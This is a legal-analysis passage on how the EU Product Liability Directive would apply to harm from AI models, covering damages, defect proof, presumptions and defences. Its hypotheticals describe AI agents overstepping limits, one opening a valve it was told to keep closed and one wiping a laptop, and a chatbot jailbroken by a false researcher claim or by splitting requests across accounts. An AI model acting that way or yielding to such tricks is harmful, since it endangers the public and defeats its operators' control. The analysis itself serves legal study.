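The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have covered some of these losses. According to EUbusiness, companies as well as individuals could have claimed under it for any type of damage that national law covers. Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products* confirms that this would have included purely financial losses, but only where the defendant had breached a duty of care. Companies now have to rely on their contracts and on national fault-based law.

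### When an insurer or a social fund takes over the claim

Article 5(2)(a) partly offsets the exclusion of organisations. It lets anyone who has taken over an injured person's right by law or contract (subrogation) claim compensation. Suppose a defective model in a chemical plant's control system causes a toxic gas leak, and a neighbour needs hospital treatment that costs €100,000. Her health insurer pays the bill, so she has not lost that money herself, but the insurer can take over her right and recover the €100,000 from the developer. Without this rule, a developer would owe less for injuring people in countries with generous health insurance.

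French courts divide such a loss between the victim and the social security fund. École Nationale de la Magistrature's *Référentiel indicatif de l'indemnisation du préjudice corporel des cours d'appel* (2024), a guide for appeal courts, gives the example of a 40-year-old woman who needs a €200 medical device every five years. Social security reimburses half, so her award covers only the other half, about €919 over her lifetime. The court uses the fund's accounts to establish what the fund paid. By contrast, French courts ignore unemployment benefit and minimum income support when they calculate lost earnings, so a victim can claim her full lost wages from whoever is liable even though the state has supported her.

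Someone who takes over a claim by subrogation gets no more rights than the injured person had. An insurer that pays for a family's burnt-out house can recover the money under the directive, but an insurer that pays for a business's burnt-out warehouse cannot. Subrogation also doesn't help a government recover the cost of a vaccination campaign, because the people it vaccinates have suffered no injury for which they could claim. Subrogation therefore raises s for events that injure people, but has very little effect on s for events that mainly damage businesses.

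### What courts award for a death

The directive sets no upper limit on compensation for death, but a developer that caused mass death would still be liable for much less than the full loss. The people who died cannot use the money, and courts do not try to put a monetary value on what they lost. Most of the compensation goes to their relatives, whose rights as indirect victims depend on national law.

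When someone dies, relatives can lose financial support and suffer grief. A 35-year-old engineer with two small children may leave a claim for decades of maintenance, while a retired widow whose children earn their own living may leave none. Many countries award a separate sum for grief. OLG München's *Endurteil v. 05.08.2021* (2021) records that the German Civil Code expressly gives a child who was conceived but not yet born a claim for lost maintenance, but has no matching provision for bereavement money.

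Awards for grief are small in much of Europe. The drafters of Germany's law had €10,000 per relative in mind, and BGH (2023), a decision of Germany's highest civil court, accepted that figure as a guide, though judges may depart from it. GDV, the German insurers' association, puts recent awards at about €10,000 to €15,000. According to Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, a German conference on traffic law, the amount depends partly on how badly the defendant behaved. Carelessness can therefore affect an award's size even where liability does not depend on it. According to the same material, the highest civil court has also made it easier for relatives to claim for their own psychological harm after a death, which could raise the total.

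The Netherlands uses fixed sums of €12,500 to €20,000 per relative, which vary with the relationship and with whether a crime caused the harm. Internetconsultatie.nl's *Wijziging Besluit vergoeding affectieschade*, a government consultation document, calls these sums symbolic and proposes raising them to between €14,000 and €22,500. CNB's *L'enfant et le dommage corporel* (2024) gives French guide figures of €20,000 to €30,000 for a spouse and €25,000 to €30,000 for a child under 18. Even the French compensation fund for victims of terrorism pays a spouse only €35,000.

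Awards are far higher in Italy. Tribunale di Milano's *Tabella integrata a punti per la liquidazione del danno non patrimoniale* (2024) gives a range of about €196,000 to €391,000 for the loss of a parent, child or spouse. The court awards points for the circumstances of the case, and the upper figure is a cap.

Governments use much higher figures when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. They base these figures on what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay €62 to lower that risk by one in 100,000, together they would pay €6.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. Schoeters, Large and colleagues (2022) estimated it at €6.2 million by asking people in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands to choose between hypothetical road journeys. For the Netherlands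 alone, SWOV's *How do we define the human costs of road crashes?* gives €6.3 million.

This table compares bereavement sums with the four-country figure. It assumes that the victim leaves a partner and two young children and that each receives the highest of the amounts above.

| | Per relative | Whole family | Share of €6.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €15,000 | €45,000 | 0.7% |
| Netherlands | €20,000 | €60,000 | 1.0% |
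| France | €30,000 | €90,000 | 1.5% |
| Italy (Milan) | €391,000 | €1.17 million | 19% |

Compensation for lost maintenance can be much larger than compensation for grief. If the Dutch family also loses €25,000 a year for twenty years, its claim rises by €500,000 before any discount for early payment. The total of €560,000 is 9% of the €6.2 million value of a statistical life. The death of a child usually involves no lost maintenance. Besides funeral costs, two German parents would receive perhaps €20,000 to €30,000 between them, less than half a percent of the value of a statistical life. By contrast, the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises governments to use the same value whatever the victim's age.

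The value of a statistical life is a poor measure of what a family should receive. Damages are meant to support the survivors, who do not need €6.2 million to replace a lost income. The value is also uncertain. The OECD now recommends $8.4 million for the EU, while its 2012 recommendation comes to $5.1 million in the same 2022 dollars. An assessment of the developer's incentive, however, must also count the loss to the person who died. Even at the lower OECD figure, the northern European awards would cover only a small part of that loss.

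A severely injured survivor can cost a developer more than a death. Tribunale di Milano's *Liquidazione del danno non patrimoniale* (2024) sets a standard award of about €1.15 million for the non-financial harm to a 41-year-old with total permanent disability. That is almost as much as three close relatives could receive for a death, and the survivor can also claim for lost earnings and lifelong care. The French guide likewise includes the cost of adapting a home and a car. In an attack with many severely injured survivors, their claims could therefore exceed those of the bereaved. By contrast, respondents in Schoeters and colleagues' research on road safety economics valued preventing a death seven times as highly as preventing a serious injury.

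### Three events compared

The next table applies these rules to one user's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, a pathogen attack that kills 5,000 people, and an AI agent that disables company networks. It assumes that the claimants can prove their cases. The amounts are illustrative.

| | User's suicide | Pathogen attack | Disabled company networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimable | Family's lost maintenance, bereavement sums, funeral | The same for each death; survivors' medical costs, lost income and suffering | Injuries to patients when hospital systems fail; private files |
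| Not claimable | Most of the value of the life lost | Most of the value of the lives lost; closed businesses; public emergency spending | Lost production; repair of company systems; professional data; public emergency spending |
| Total loss | €6.2 million | €60 billion | €10 billion |
| Claimable amount | €560,000 | €7 billion | €200 million |
| Compensable share (s) | 9% | 12% | 2% |

The suicide column uses the Dutch family above and leaves out funeral costs, which would hardly change the result. In the pathogen attack, deaths account for €31 billion of the loss, illness for €8 billion, closed businesses for €15 billion and public spending for €6 billion. Claims average €300,000 per death because many victims have no dependants. Survivors and their insurers claim €5.5 billion. If every death instead led to claims of €1.5 million, which is possible at Milan's rates, s would rise to 22%.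 The share is low for the network failure because nearly all the victims are companies. It would be much higher if the failure of hospital systems killed many patients.

On these figures, a family's claim covers much the same small fraction of the loss whether one person dies or 5,000 do, and an epidemic adds many survivors with larger claims. The rules on damage therefore do not favour everyday injuries over mass death. They differ more sharply in how they treat physical and economic harm. With the same chance of success and the same delay as in the earlier example of a severe harm, the developer would expect to bear about 2% of the loss from the pathogen attack but only 0.3% of the loss from the network failure. The directive therefore gives the developer more reason to stop its model from helping to make a virus than to stop an agent from shutting down companies, even when the two would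 do equal damage.

A pathogen would spread beyond the EU. Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that courts may apply the law of the place where harm occurs, and that compensation standards differ widely between countries. Families outside the EU might therefore have to claim under weaker laws than the directive, and the developer would then pay a smaller share of the worldwide loss.

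Tran also argues that a catastrophic AI harm would exceed any single state's capacity to provide remedies. In the extreme case, there would be no working courts, or nobody alive to bring a claim. The developer would then pay nothing for the greatest loss. The directive therefore gives the developer a financial reason to prevent such a catastrophe only if the same safeguards also prevent smaller disasters whose victims can sue.

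## Proving that an AI model was defective

Even when the directive covers a loss, the developer pays nothing unless the victims win their case. Their chance of winning is part of q in the formula for expected liability, and it depends heavily on whether they can prove that the model was defective. Article 7 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) refers to the safety that a person may expect, and the recitals explain that this standard is set by the public at large, not by any particular user.

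### The defect test for a general-purpose model

A court has to consider all the circumstances, and Article 7 lists nine of them. They are fairly easy to apply to a phone charger, which has one use. They are harder to apply to a frontier model, which may write a wedding speech, comment on a rash and run commands on a company's servers, because people expect a different degree of safety for each task.

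Whether a model is defective depends partly on its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The recitals of the EU Product Liability Directive give as examples a machine operator whose concentration lapses and children behaving as children do. A developer can therefore foresee that teenagers will confide in its chatbot even if its terms of service exclude them. Deliberate crime fits these examples less well, although developers plainly foresee it, since they test their models for it before release. Warnings, such as a line under the chat window stating that the model makes mistakes, cannot make an otherwise defective model safe.

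A court also considers a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. An example would be an assistant that remembers past conversations and gradually starts to encourage a user's delusions. Most of the surprising behaviour of frontier models arises during training, before release. A court considers that behaviour anyway, as one of the product's characteristics, so a developer would gain little by arguing that the recital covers only learning after release.

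Courts also consider the foreseeable effects of connected products when deciding whether a product is defective. Customers routinely connect agents to email accounts and web browsers, so an agent that is safe only in isolation may be defective. Poor cybersecurity can also be a defect, for example if an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that make an agent reading it send the user's files to a stranger. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) names two EU laws whose safety requirements courts may consult, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, which is a safety law for AI that regulators enforce.

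Courts normally judge a product by the safety people could expect when it went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, courts also consider what people could expect when that control ended. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control until it switches the model off, so a court could judge a model released in 2027 by what the public expects in 2029. A developer that lets people download a model might argue that it lost control at the time of the download. If a court agreed, later increases in expected safety would not apply to the downloaded version, which is the hardest to repair.

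Courts also consider a recall or a regulator's intervention, but neither creates a presumption of defect by itself. If a product is meant to prevent damage, courts consider whether it failed to do so. This could apply to a filter sold to block dangerous biology requests.

### How much safety the public may expect

In *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13), health insurers sought the cost of replacing certain pacemakers and implantable defibrillators after the manufacturer found that some of them might fail. Nobody had shown that the patients' own devices were faulty. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, ruled that patients could expect especially high safety, given what the devices did and how vulnerable the patients were. It referred to the devices' "abnormal potential for damage" and held that a court may treat every product in a series as defective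 once the series has a potential defect.

Sanchez-Graells, in *Don't skip a beat*, takes the judgment to mean that the greater the potential damage, the lower the threshold for liability. On that reading, the public could expect more safety from a model that can help design a virus than from one that only corrects spelling. The analogy is imperfect, because users do not depend on a chatbot to stay alive, and most of the people it endangers are not its users. But the directive's recitals state the principle for products with an especially high risk of causing damage, and give life-sustaining devices only as an example.

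The ruling on series also suits AI, because everyone who uses the same version of a model uses the same trained network, so a weakness in its training affects all of them. But models answer partly at random, so one dangerous answer does not prove that the whole version is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Buiten (2023), in *Product Liability for Defective AI*, concludes that courts will have to set an acceptable failure rate for autonomous systems.

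A failure rate is a reasonable measure for medical advice, where a court could compare the model with a doctor. It is less useful for severe harm. Suppose a model refuses a request for help with a pathogen 999 times out of 1,000. If each attempt is independent, a person who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A court would learn more from how long skilled testers needed to break through the safeguards than from the average failure rate.

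### Whether strict liability is really fault by another name

American courts often ask whether the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design. *Operational Agency* (2026) traces this test to Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a precaution is necessary if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. The paper argues that an AI model's safeguards are an unreasonable design if users can easily get round them and sturdier ones were feasible.

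Suppose a filter for dangerous biology requests would cost a developer €12 million a year, including business lost when the filter blocked legitimate research. If the filter lowered the yearly chance of a €60 billion attack from 0.2% to 0.1%, it would prevent €60 million of expected loss, and a court applying the formula would find the model defective without the filter. But an expert for the developer might say that the filter lowers the chance by only 0.01 percentage points. On that estimate, the filter would prevent €6 million of expected loss, which is less than it costs, and the court would not find the model defective. Nobody has data on past attacks that could show which estimate is right.

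The directive does not require a claimant to present an alternative design. Buiten proposes a test that weighs a design's risks against its usefulness, and European courts could compare designs as one of the circumstances they consider. Under Article 7(3), however, a product is not defective for the sole reason that a better one exists or appears later. If a competitor's model resists attacks that a developer's model does not, this is useful evidence but cannot decide the case alone. The same rule covers updates, which should reduce the fear that a safety fix will count as an admission.

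If courts do compare designs, strict liability comes close to fault-based liability, as it already does in American law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes this as a drift towards negligence, or liability for carelessness. In Europe, the resemblance dates from the first directive, in 1985. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, describes that directive as a compromise in which industry accepted the label of strict liability while the definition of defect kept essential parts of the negligence analysis.

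Defect-based liability most resembles negligence for deliberate design choices, such as how much virology to leave in the training data. To decide whether such a choice made the model defective, a judge must weigh much the same things as in a negligence case. The two rules differ more when a safeguard fails by accident. If a coding error switches off a filter for one group of users, the developer cannot escape liability by showing that competent engineers had checked the code, or by pleading a shortage of staff or a rushed release. Mayrhofer, in *Product Liability in the Age of AI*, considers the defect-based approach too limited for AI and favours adding "truly" strict liability, which would not require victims to prove a defect, for particularly dangerous products.

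A defect standard can still give a developer a stronger incentive than pure strict liability when compensation is incomplete. If a developer owes nothing once its model is safe enough, reaching that standard eliminates all of its expected liability. The earlier disaster would cause a loss of €50 billion and has an initial probability of 5%, which every additional €10 million of precautions halves. Under pure strict liability, the developer spends the ideal €74 million only if it bears the whole loss. If courts instead set the defect standard at that level and never made mistakes, the developer would spend €74 million as long as it expected to bear at least 37% of the loss if its model fell short.

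However, even this effect disappears at the 5% share in the earlier table. The developer would spend about €31 million and accept about €14 million in expected liability, which together is much less than the cost of meeting the standard.

### Whether a harmful answer is a product

A developer may not need to argue about safety if it can persuade the court that the harm came from information, which is not a product under recital 13.

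The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that a newspaper containing incorrect health advice was not a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatism to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court reasoned that the advice was a service, that the newspaper was only its medium, and that the mistake was unrelated to the newspaper's inherent characteristics. The reader could still bring a claim based on fault.

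A chatbot that gives the same advice differs from a newspaper in how its words relate to the product. The newspaper would have been the same physical product with a different article in it. A model generates its answers, and its tendency to give dangerous ones results from its training and safeguards. A claimant can therefore base her claim on the software's behaviour, such as failing to detect that a user was suicidal or abandoning a refusal after the fifth attempt. Under Recital 13, software can cause damage "through its execution".

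This argument is strongest when a model takes an action. If an agent shuts down a pump, nobody can plausibly claim that it only provided information. The argument is weaker when a model repeats a textbook passage that the user could have read in a library. The directive also treats some information as a product, namely digital files that control machinery to make a physical object, such as a design file for a 3D printer. A model that writes instructions for a laboratory machine to execute may therefore be treated differently from one that explains the same procedure in prose.

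The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes distinguishing software from services by asking whether the provider makes software available as a tool for users, which the directive covers, or itself uses software to deliver a service, which the directive does not cover as such. On its criteria, a companion chatbot for consumers is clearly a product. Even if a court considered a chatbot a service, a victim might sue over a defective program used to provide the service or a defective app that depends on it, though the Court of Justice would have to approve both routes.

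The institute sees causation as another hurdle when software only prompts a human to make the decision that leads to harm. This applies to a suicide after a conversation with a chatbot and to an attack that a chatbot helped to plan. How serious the hurdle is will depend largely on national law. It does not arise when an AI agent causes harm by acting on its own.

### Getting evidence from the developer

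Once a lawsuit has begun, Article 9 lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The claimant first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.

The order can require a developer to compile new documents from evidence it already has, such as a table of every test in which the model helped with a pathogen. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable way, which matters if the raw evidence is millions of lines of logs. But under the recitals, courts should prevent unfocused searches. The recitals also protect trade secrets and communications with lawyers, so a judge may limit who can read a document or attend a hearing.

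Article 9 requires disclosure only from the parties to a lawsuit. A family suing a medical app's manufacturer can therefore use Article 9 to obtain test results from the developer of the app's AI model only if they sue the developer too. The defendant can also demand evidence from the claimant, such as a dead relative's full chat history. Victims who bring fault-based claims must rely on national disclosure rules. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the abandoned AI Liability Directive would have given them access to documentation of high-risk AI systems.

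### When the court presumes a defect

The 1985 directive already placed the burden of proof on the claimant, but national law determined what evidence was sufficient. The leading case concerned a Frenchman who showed symptoms of multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination and later died. Scientists had not established that the vaccine could cause the disease. Before the judgment, the independent *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek* (Bobek, 2017) advised that requiring medical research as proof would make some valid claims impossible.

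In *N. W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur MSD and Others* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a national court could rely on serious, specific and consistent evidence if it made a defect the most plausible explanation for the damage. Such evidence could include a short interval between vaccination and the symptoms, no family history of the disease and a significant number of similar reported cases. But national law could not treat a fixed set of facts as automatic proof of causation, because this would undermine the rule that the victim bears the burden of proof.

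Article 10 of the new directive keeps the burden of proof on the claimant but adds five presumptions that the defendant can rebut.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | Defect | A developer withholds its safety tests |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this damage | Defect | A system lacks a log that the law requires |
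| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect | An agent asked to sort photos wipes the whole laptop |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | An agent with a known file-wiping fault was running when files vanished |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Experts cannot explain a network's decision |

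The malfunction rule will rarely help claimants after a deliberate attack. The recitals describe foreseeable use in this context as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and a model that helps a terrorist as asked has not obviously malfunctioned. The presumption of typical damage may also do little to help them after a new kind of disaster, because courts are to judge what is typical mainly from similar cases. The first victims of an epidemic that a model helped to cause would have no earlier cases to cite, whereas families who sue over suicides can point to other suicides, just as the French family could point to other patients.

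Claimants would depend on the last presumption in the table. The recitals mention machine learning as a reason proof may be too difficult, and a claimant need not explain how the AI system works or why this makes her case harder. She has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, whereas national law often demands a high degree of probability. The directive doesn't put a figure on "likely", so judges have to decide what is enough.

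### A claim from start to finish

Suppose an AI agent that controls part of a chemical plant opens a valve, and a neighbour inhales toxic gas. The plant's software comes from a small company and runs on a frontier developer's model.

1. The neighbour sues both companies. She files her medical records, an accident report showing that the agent opened a valve it had instructions to keep closed, and two published accounts of the same model ignoring such instructions elsewhere. Her claim is now plausible, though she has not yet proved a defect.
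2. She asks for the agent's log, the developer's tests of whether the model obeys operating limits, and all customer complaints. The developer objects. The judge restricts the complaints to those about ignored limits and allows only the lawyers and experts to see the tests.
3. If the developer refuses to hand over the tests, the court presumes that the model was defective. The developer must then prove that it was not.
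4. If the developer complies, the neighbour can argue from the log that the agent obviously malfunctioned. The developer replies that a faulty sensor had reported a dangerous rise in pressure, so the malfunction is no longer obvious.
5. Her expert cannot reconstruct why the model opened the valve, but puts the probability of a defect at 65%. Under a national rule that demanded near certainty, she would lose. If the judge accepts that proof is excessively difficult and that 65% makes a defect likely, the court presumes the defect.
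6. Gas poisoning is typical of a failure in valve control, so the court presumes the causal link too. The developer can still win by showing that any safe system would have opened the valve on the same sensor reading, or by proving a defence.

### How the AI Act can help a claimant

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. If these duties are mandatory product safety requirements, a claimant who proves a breach can ask the court to presume a defect.

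The text of the directive supports both answers. Its recitals stress the close relationship between safety rules and liability, and the duty to mitigate systemic risks is partly meant to protect health and public safety. But the presumption applies only when the product itself fails to comply, and most of these duties concern the company's conduct. For example, a developer that reports an incident late breaks the law, but the delay doesn't make its model more dangerous.

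Courts will probably have to distinguish between the duties. If a developer knows that its model gives effective help with pathogens and releases it without mitigating the risk, the breach leaves a flaw in the product itself, and the case for the presumption is strong. Poor record-keeping is a weaker basis for it. Even without the presumption, a breach can be evidence of a defect, because courts must consider relevant safety requirements when they assess defectiveness. How often claimants can cite an official finding of a breach will depend on how actively regulators enforce the AI Act.

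The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet these duties. Departing from it does not in itself breach a mandatory requirement, although it may be informative. Following it does not guarantee immunity, since the directive excuses a defect only when compliance with legal requirements caused it. The Code can also help claimants find evidence. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must define who oversees, owns, monitors and checks systemic risks, and describe this in their safety frameworks. A claimant's lawyer could use such a description to request specific documents.

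The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that manage electricity or water supplies. These rules require logs, human oversight and a suitable level of accuracy, which are much easier to treat as properties of a product. Because the EU has delayed the rules to December 2027, claimants cannot yet use a breach of them to obtain the presumption of defectiveness. The delay mainly benefits companies that build such systems from a frontier model. The duties for models with systemic risk already apply, although *Catastrophic Liability* notes that developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

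### What the developer can prove in its defence

A developer whose model is found defective can still rely on the development-risk defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. The European Commission sued Britain for defining this defence in national law by what a producer of similar products "might be expected" to discover, which the Commission thought turned strict liability into negligence. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), partly because no British court had misapplied the rule, but it explained how strict the defence is.

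The Court held that a producer cannot defend itself by pointing to industry practice, but that knowledge counts against the producer only if it was accessible at the time. A method of defeating safeguards that a student has posted on a public forum is therefore likely to count against every developer, while a result that a rival laboratory has kept secret probably does not.

Software developers appear to keep the development-risk defence, which is that nobody could have discovered the defect, even while the software is under their control. The exception in Article 11(2) removes only the separate defence that the defect arose after the product went on the market. Some lawyers read the law differently, and Product Law Perspective (2026) states that a company cannot use the development-risk defence when the defect lies in software under its control. Continued control does make the defence harder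 to use, because knowledge from the whole period of control can count. If researchers publish a dangerous flaw in March and the developer still offers the unchanged model in June, the developer can hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the flaw.

Whether the defence succeeds will depend largely on how courts describe the defect. Researchers have known for years that clever wording can defeat a model's safeguards. If courts describe the defect as "safeguards that determined users can defeat", developers can discover it in almost any model, and the defence fails. If they treat each new wording as revealing a separate defect, the defence could succeed repeatedly. Either way, the defence does not protect a developer that knows about a danger but does not know how to remove it, so such a developer has a reason to delay release.

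Article 18 lets member states deny the defence. They can keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce proportionate new exclusions for specific categories of products if doing so serves a public interest such as public security or health. A government could thus propose to remove the defence for frontier models, but it would then have to wait up to six months, during which the Commission may give a non-binding opinion. Removing the defence might have only a modest practical effect, since Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research foundation that studied it for the Commission in the early 2000s, found that its use in Europe was rather limited.

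When its model is a component of another product, the developer can also use the component maker's defence in Article 11(1)(f). In the chemical plant case, it could try to attribute the defect to the design of the control system by proving that the small software company had gone against the developer's published guidance and let the agent control the valves without human approval. That explanation would be hard to believe if the same model had ignored operating limits in several other customers' products. The part of the defence about a customer's instructions matters less for a developer that sells one standard model to thousands of customers.

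### Safety tests as evidence for both sides

A developer that tests its model thoroughly can use the results to rebut a presumption or to show that even advanced methods could not reveal a defect. But the results can also hurt its case. If a test before release showed that the model could guide a beginner through growing a virus, the victims of an attack would have strong evidence that the developer could foresee the danger.

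Court-ordered disclosure could tempt a company to test less, since a court cannot order it to disclose results from tests it never ran. The directive partly counters this temptation, because a company that did not know about a defect cannot use the development-risk defence if anyone could have discovered the defect with accessible knowledge, and one with no records will find it hard to rebut a presumption. The AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to test them.

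More subtly, a developer could keep testing but control how it records the results. It could ask its safety staff to avoid blunt language, or commission its most sensitive tests through lawyers in the hope that legal privilege will protect them. Engineers might then hesitate to write down a warning that their colleagues need. A developer that expects the court to see its tests has the best reason to act on them before release, because it can defend itself much more easily if its records show that it fixed a danger than if they show that it knew of the danger and did nothing.

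## Mass-casualty attacks by people who misuse a model

Suppose a man with some training in biology spends four months asking a chatbot how to grow and spread a dangerous virus. The chatbot runs on its developer's servers, and he pays for an ordinary subscription. The model refuses at first but answers once he claims to be a vaccine researcher. He releases the virus, and 5,000 people die in Germany, France and Italy. Police find the conversations on his laptop. He has died of the disease and left no money, so the victims' families sue the developer.

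The families need to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the deaths. The attacker's crime complicates both.

### Whether the developer should have expected this crime

Recital 31 counts misuse as foreseeable use if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The developer could argue that using a model to commit mass murder is clearly unreasonable, and therefore isn't foreseeable use.

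That argument will probably fail. Courts must take cybersecurity requirements into account when they assess a product, and this rule would make no sense if they had to ignore criminals. Under Recital 55 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a vulnerability can likewise make a product less safe than the public may expect, even though the person who exploits it usually commits a crime.

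The families would still have to show that the developer could have expected an attack of this kind, because Wagner reads the directive as covering only reasonably foreseeable harm. Developers have supplied much of the evidence themselves. In 2023, leading companies promised the White House to test whether their systems made weapons easier to develop. *Operational Agency* notes that American courts accept a company's own safety reports as proof of what it could foresee. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that several heads of AI companies have predicted that AI may end the world, and warns against assuming that developers can predict the benefits of their models but not the harm.

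The developer might reply that nobody foresaw this man, this virus or the story he told. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to judge foreseeability more generally, so that a type of failure can be foreseeable even if the particular incident was not. The paper accepts that this helps establish a duty of care but finds that it does not settle how to divide fault among the people involved. Under the directive, the families don't need to show how fault is divided, because they can claim the full amount from any liable company. Foreseeability is therefore likely to be the easiest part of their case.

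### What the model should have refused

A model is not defective merely because it helped a criminal. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empties it. Ramakrishnan finds it implausible that the developer should be liable for the theft. The developer probably would not be liable under the directive either, because the public does not expect a programming tutor to refuse to teach everyone who might misuse the skill. The same would be true of a model that taught an attacker ordinary laboratory technique.

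The families have a stronger case because the model refused a dangerous request, then answered it when the attacker gave a reason that nobody had checked. A more careful attacker would split the project into hundreds of harmless-looking questions and ask them from several accounts. No single answer would be dangerous, so only a system that looked for patterns across conversations could detect the plan.

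Ramakrishnan uses poor monitoring of users to illustrate a weakness of product liability, which focuses on the finished product rather than on how the company runs it. The families could argue that the monitoring software is part of the product. They would struggle to argue that about a review team too small to read the software's alerts, so they might need a fault-based claim under national law for that failure.

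### Whether the attacker would have succeeded anyway

To show that the defect caused the deaths, the families have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the same model had had adequate safeguards. Showing that the attacker would have failed without any AI is not enough.

Ramakrishnan describes a similar problem in American fault-based law, where victims must show that the careless part of a company's conduct caused their injury. Gabriel Weil, another American legal scholar, argues that proving this will be so difficult with AI models that developers should be strictly liable. His argument supports a rule that requires victims only to trace the harm to the model. The directive also imposes a form of strict liability, but it leaves much of the difficulty in place.

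Let p₁ be the attacker's chance of success with the defective model, and p₀ his chance if the model had had adequate safeguards. Given that he succeeded, the probability that the defect made the difference is

1 − p₀/p₁

as long as the model's help never turned a success into a failure. Suppose attackers like him succeed 10% of the time with the model's help and 2% of the time without it.

| Effect of adequate safeguards | Chance of success with them (p₀) | Probability that the defect made the difference |
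|---|---|---|
| They always stop him from getting help | 2% | 80% |
| He has a 30% chance of getting past them | 4.4% | 56% |
| He has the same 30% chance and, if they stop him, a 50% chance of getting equal help from another model | 7.2% | 28% |

In the last row, the developer benefits from its competitors' weak safeguards. If the attacker could have used any of several models, each developer can argue that he would have switched to another one. This argument becomes more convincing as safeguards across the industry get worse, so the threat of liability is weakest when better safeguards are most needed. Better safeguards at one developer also prevent fewer attacks in that situation, but if every developer makes this argument, none of them pays for the danger they created together.

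Sometimes the model's help affects only the scale of an attack. If an attacker would have killed 50 people without it and killed 5,000 with it, the model's defect caused 4,950 deaths. No family can prove that their relative would otherwise have survived, but each can put the probability at 99%.

The presumptions in Article 10 help the families only partly. If they prove the defect and the court accepts that mass death is typical of it, the developer has to prove that the attack would have succeeded without the defect. Under the recitals, courts should decide what is typical based "primarily" on similar cases. The first victims of such an attack have none to cite, but "primarily" leaves room for other grounds, so the families could argue that mass death is what a safeguard against biological weapons is supposed to prevent.

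American judges have reasoned in a similar way. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, held that when an act is careless because it raises the risk of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, this is enough to support a finding that the carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan expects American courts to be similarly lenient about causation in AI cases when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

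The families could also rely on the presumption for claimants who face excessive difficulty. Their difficulty lies more in proving how skilled and determined a dead attacker was than in the complexity of the AI. That should not exclude them, because the directive mentions technical and scientific complexity only as examples of difficulty. They would still have to show that the defect was a likely cause. A court might accept that a 56% probability meets this standard, but would have difficulty accepting 28%.

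French law may let the French families recover part of their losses. Wagner reports that French courts have compensated people for the loss of a chance under the national version of the 1985 directive, and describes this as a form of liability in proportion to the risk the defendant added. If a French court applied this approach to the attack and the families had lost €2 billion, it could award them 28%, or €560 million. A court that required proof that the defect more likely than not caused the attack would award nothing. Proportional awards would also give developers more reason to prevent such attacks, because a developer could not avoid paying just by keeping the probability that a defect was the cause below that threshold in every case.

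### Whether the attacker's crime excuses the developer

If the families prove that the defect helped to cause the deaths, then under Article 13(1) of the European Union directive a court cannot reduce the developer's liability to them on the ground that the attacker was also to blame. Even a judge who considered the attacker 99% to blame would have to order the developer to pay in full. National law may let the developer recover a contribution from the attacker, but he left no money.

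The third party in recital 55's example is a hacker, and a commentary published by Mondaq concludes that manufacturers will be responsible for damage that hackers cause intentionally. A chatbot whose refusals can be defeated with a false story resembles a product with a security flaw, since both let someone use the product in a way its maker tried to prevent. But a hacker often attacks the product's owner, while the man in this case was the developer's own customer and attacked strangers. Article 13(1) does not distinguish between these situations, but the developer could argue that the recital's example does not fit this case.

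Its better argument is that Article 13(1) applies only if the defect was a cause of the damage. The directive does not define causation, so national courts may start from their own rules. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes the defence of *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that breaks the chain of causation. A developer could argue that a user breaks the chain by jailbreaking its model, which means tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. If a court agreed, it would treat the crime as the only legal cause of the deaths, and the families would lose.

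That result would be hard to reconcile with recital 55, because the hacker in its example also acts deliberately. If every deliberate crime broke the chain of causation, Article 13(1) would protect almost no one injured by a hacker. The Court of Justice may have to decide how far national rules on causation can limit the article.

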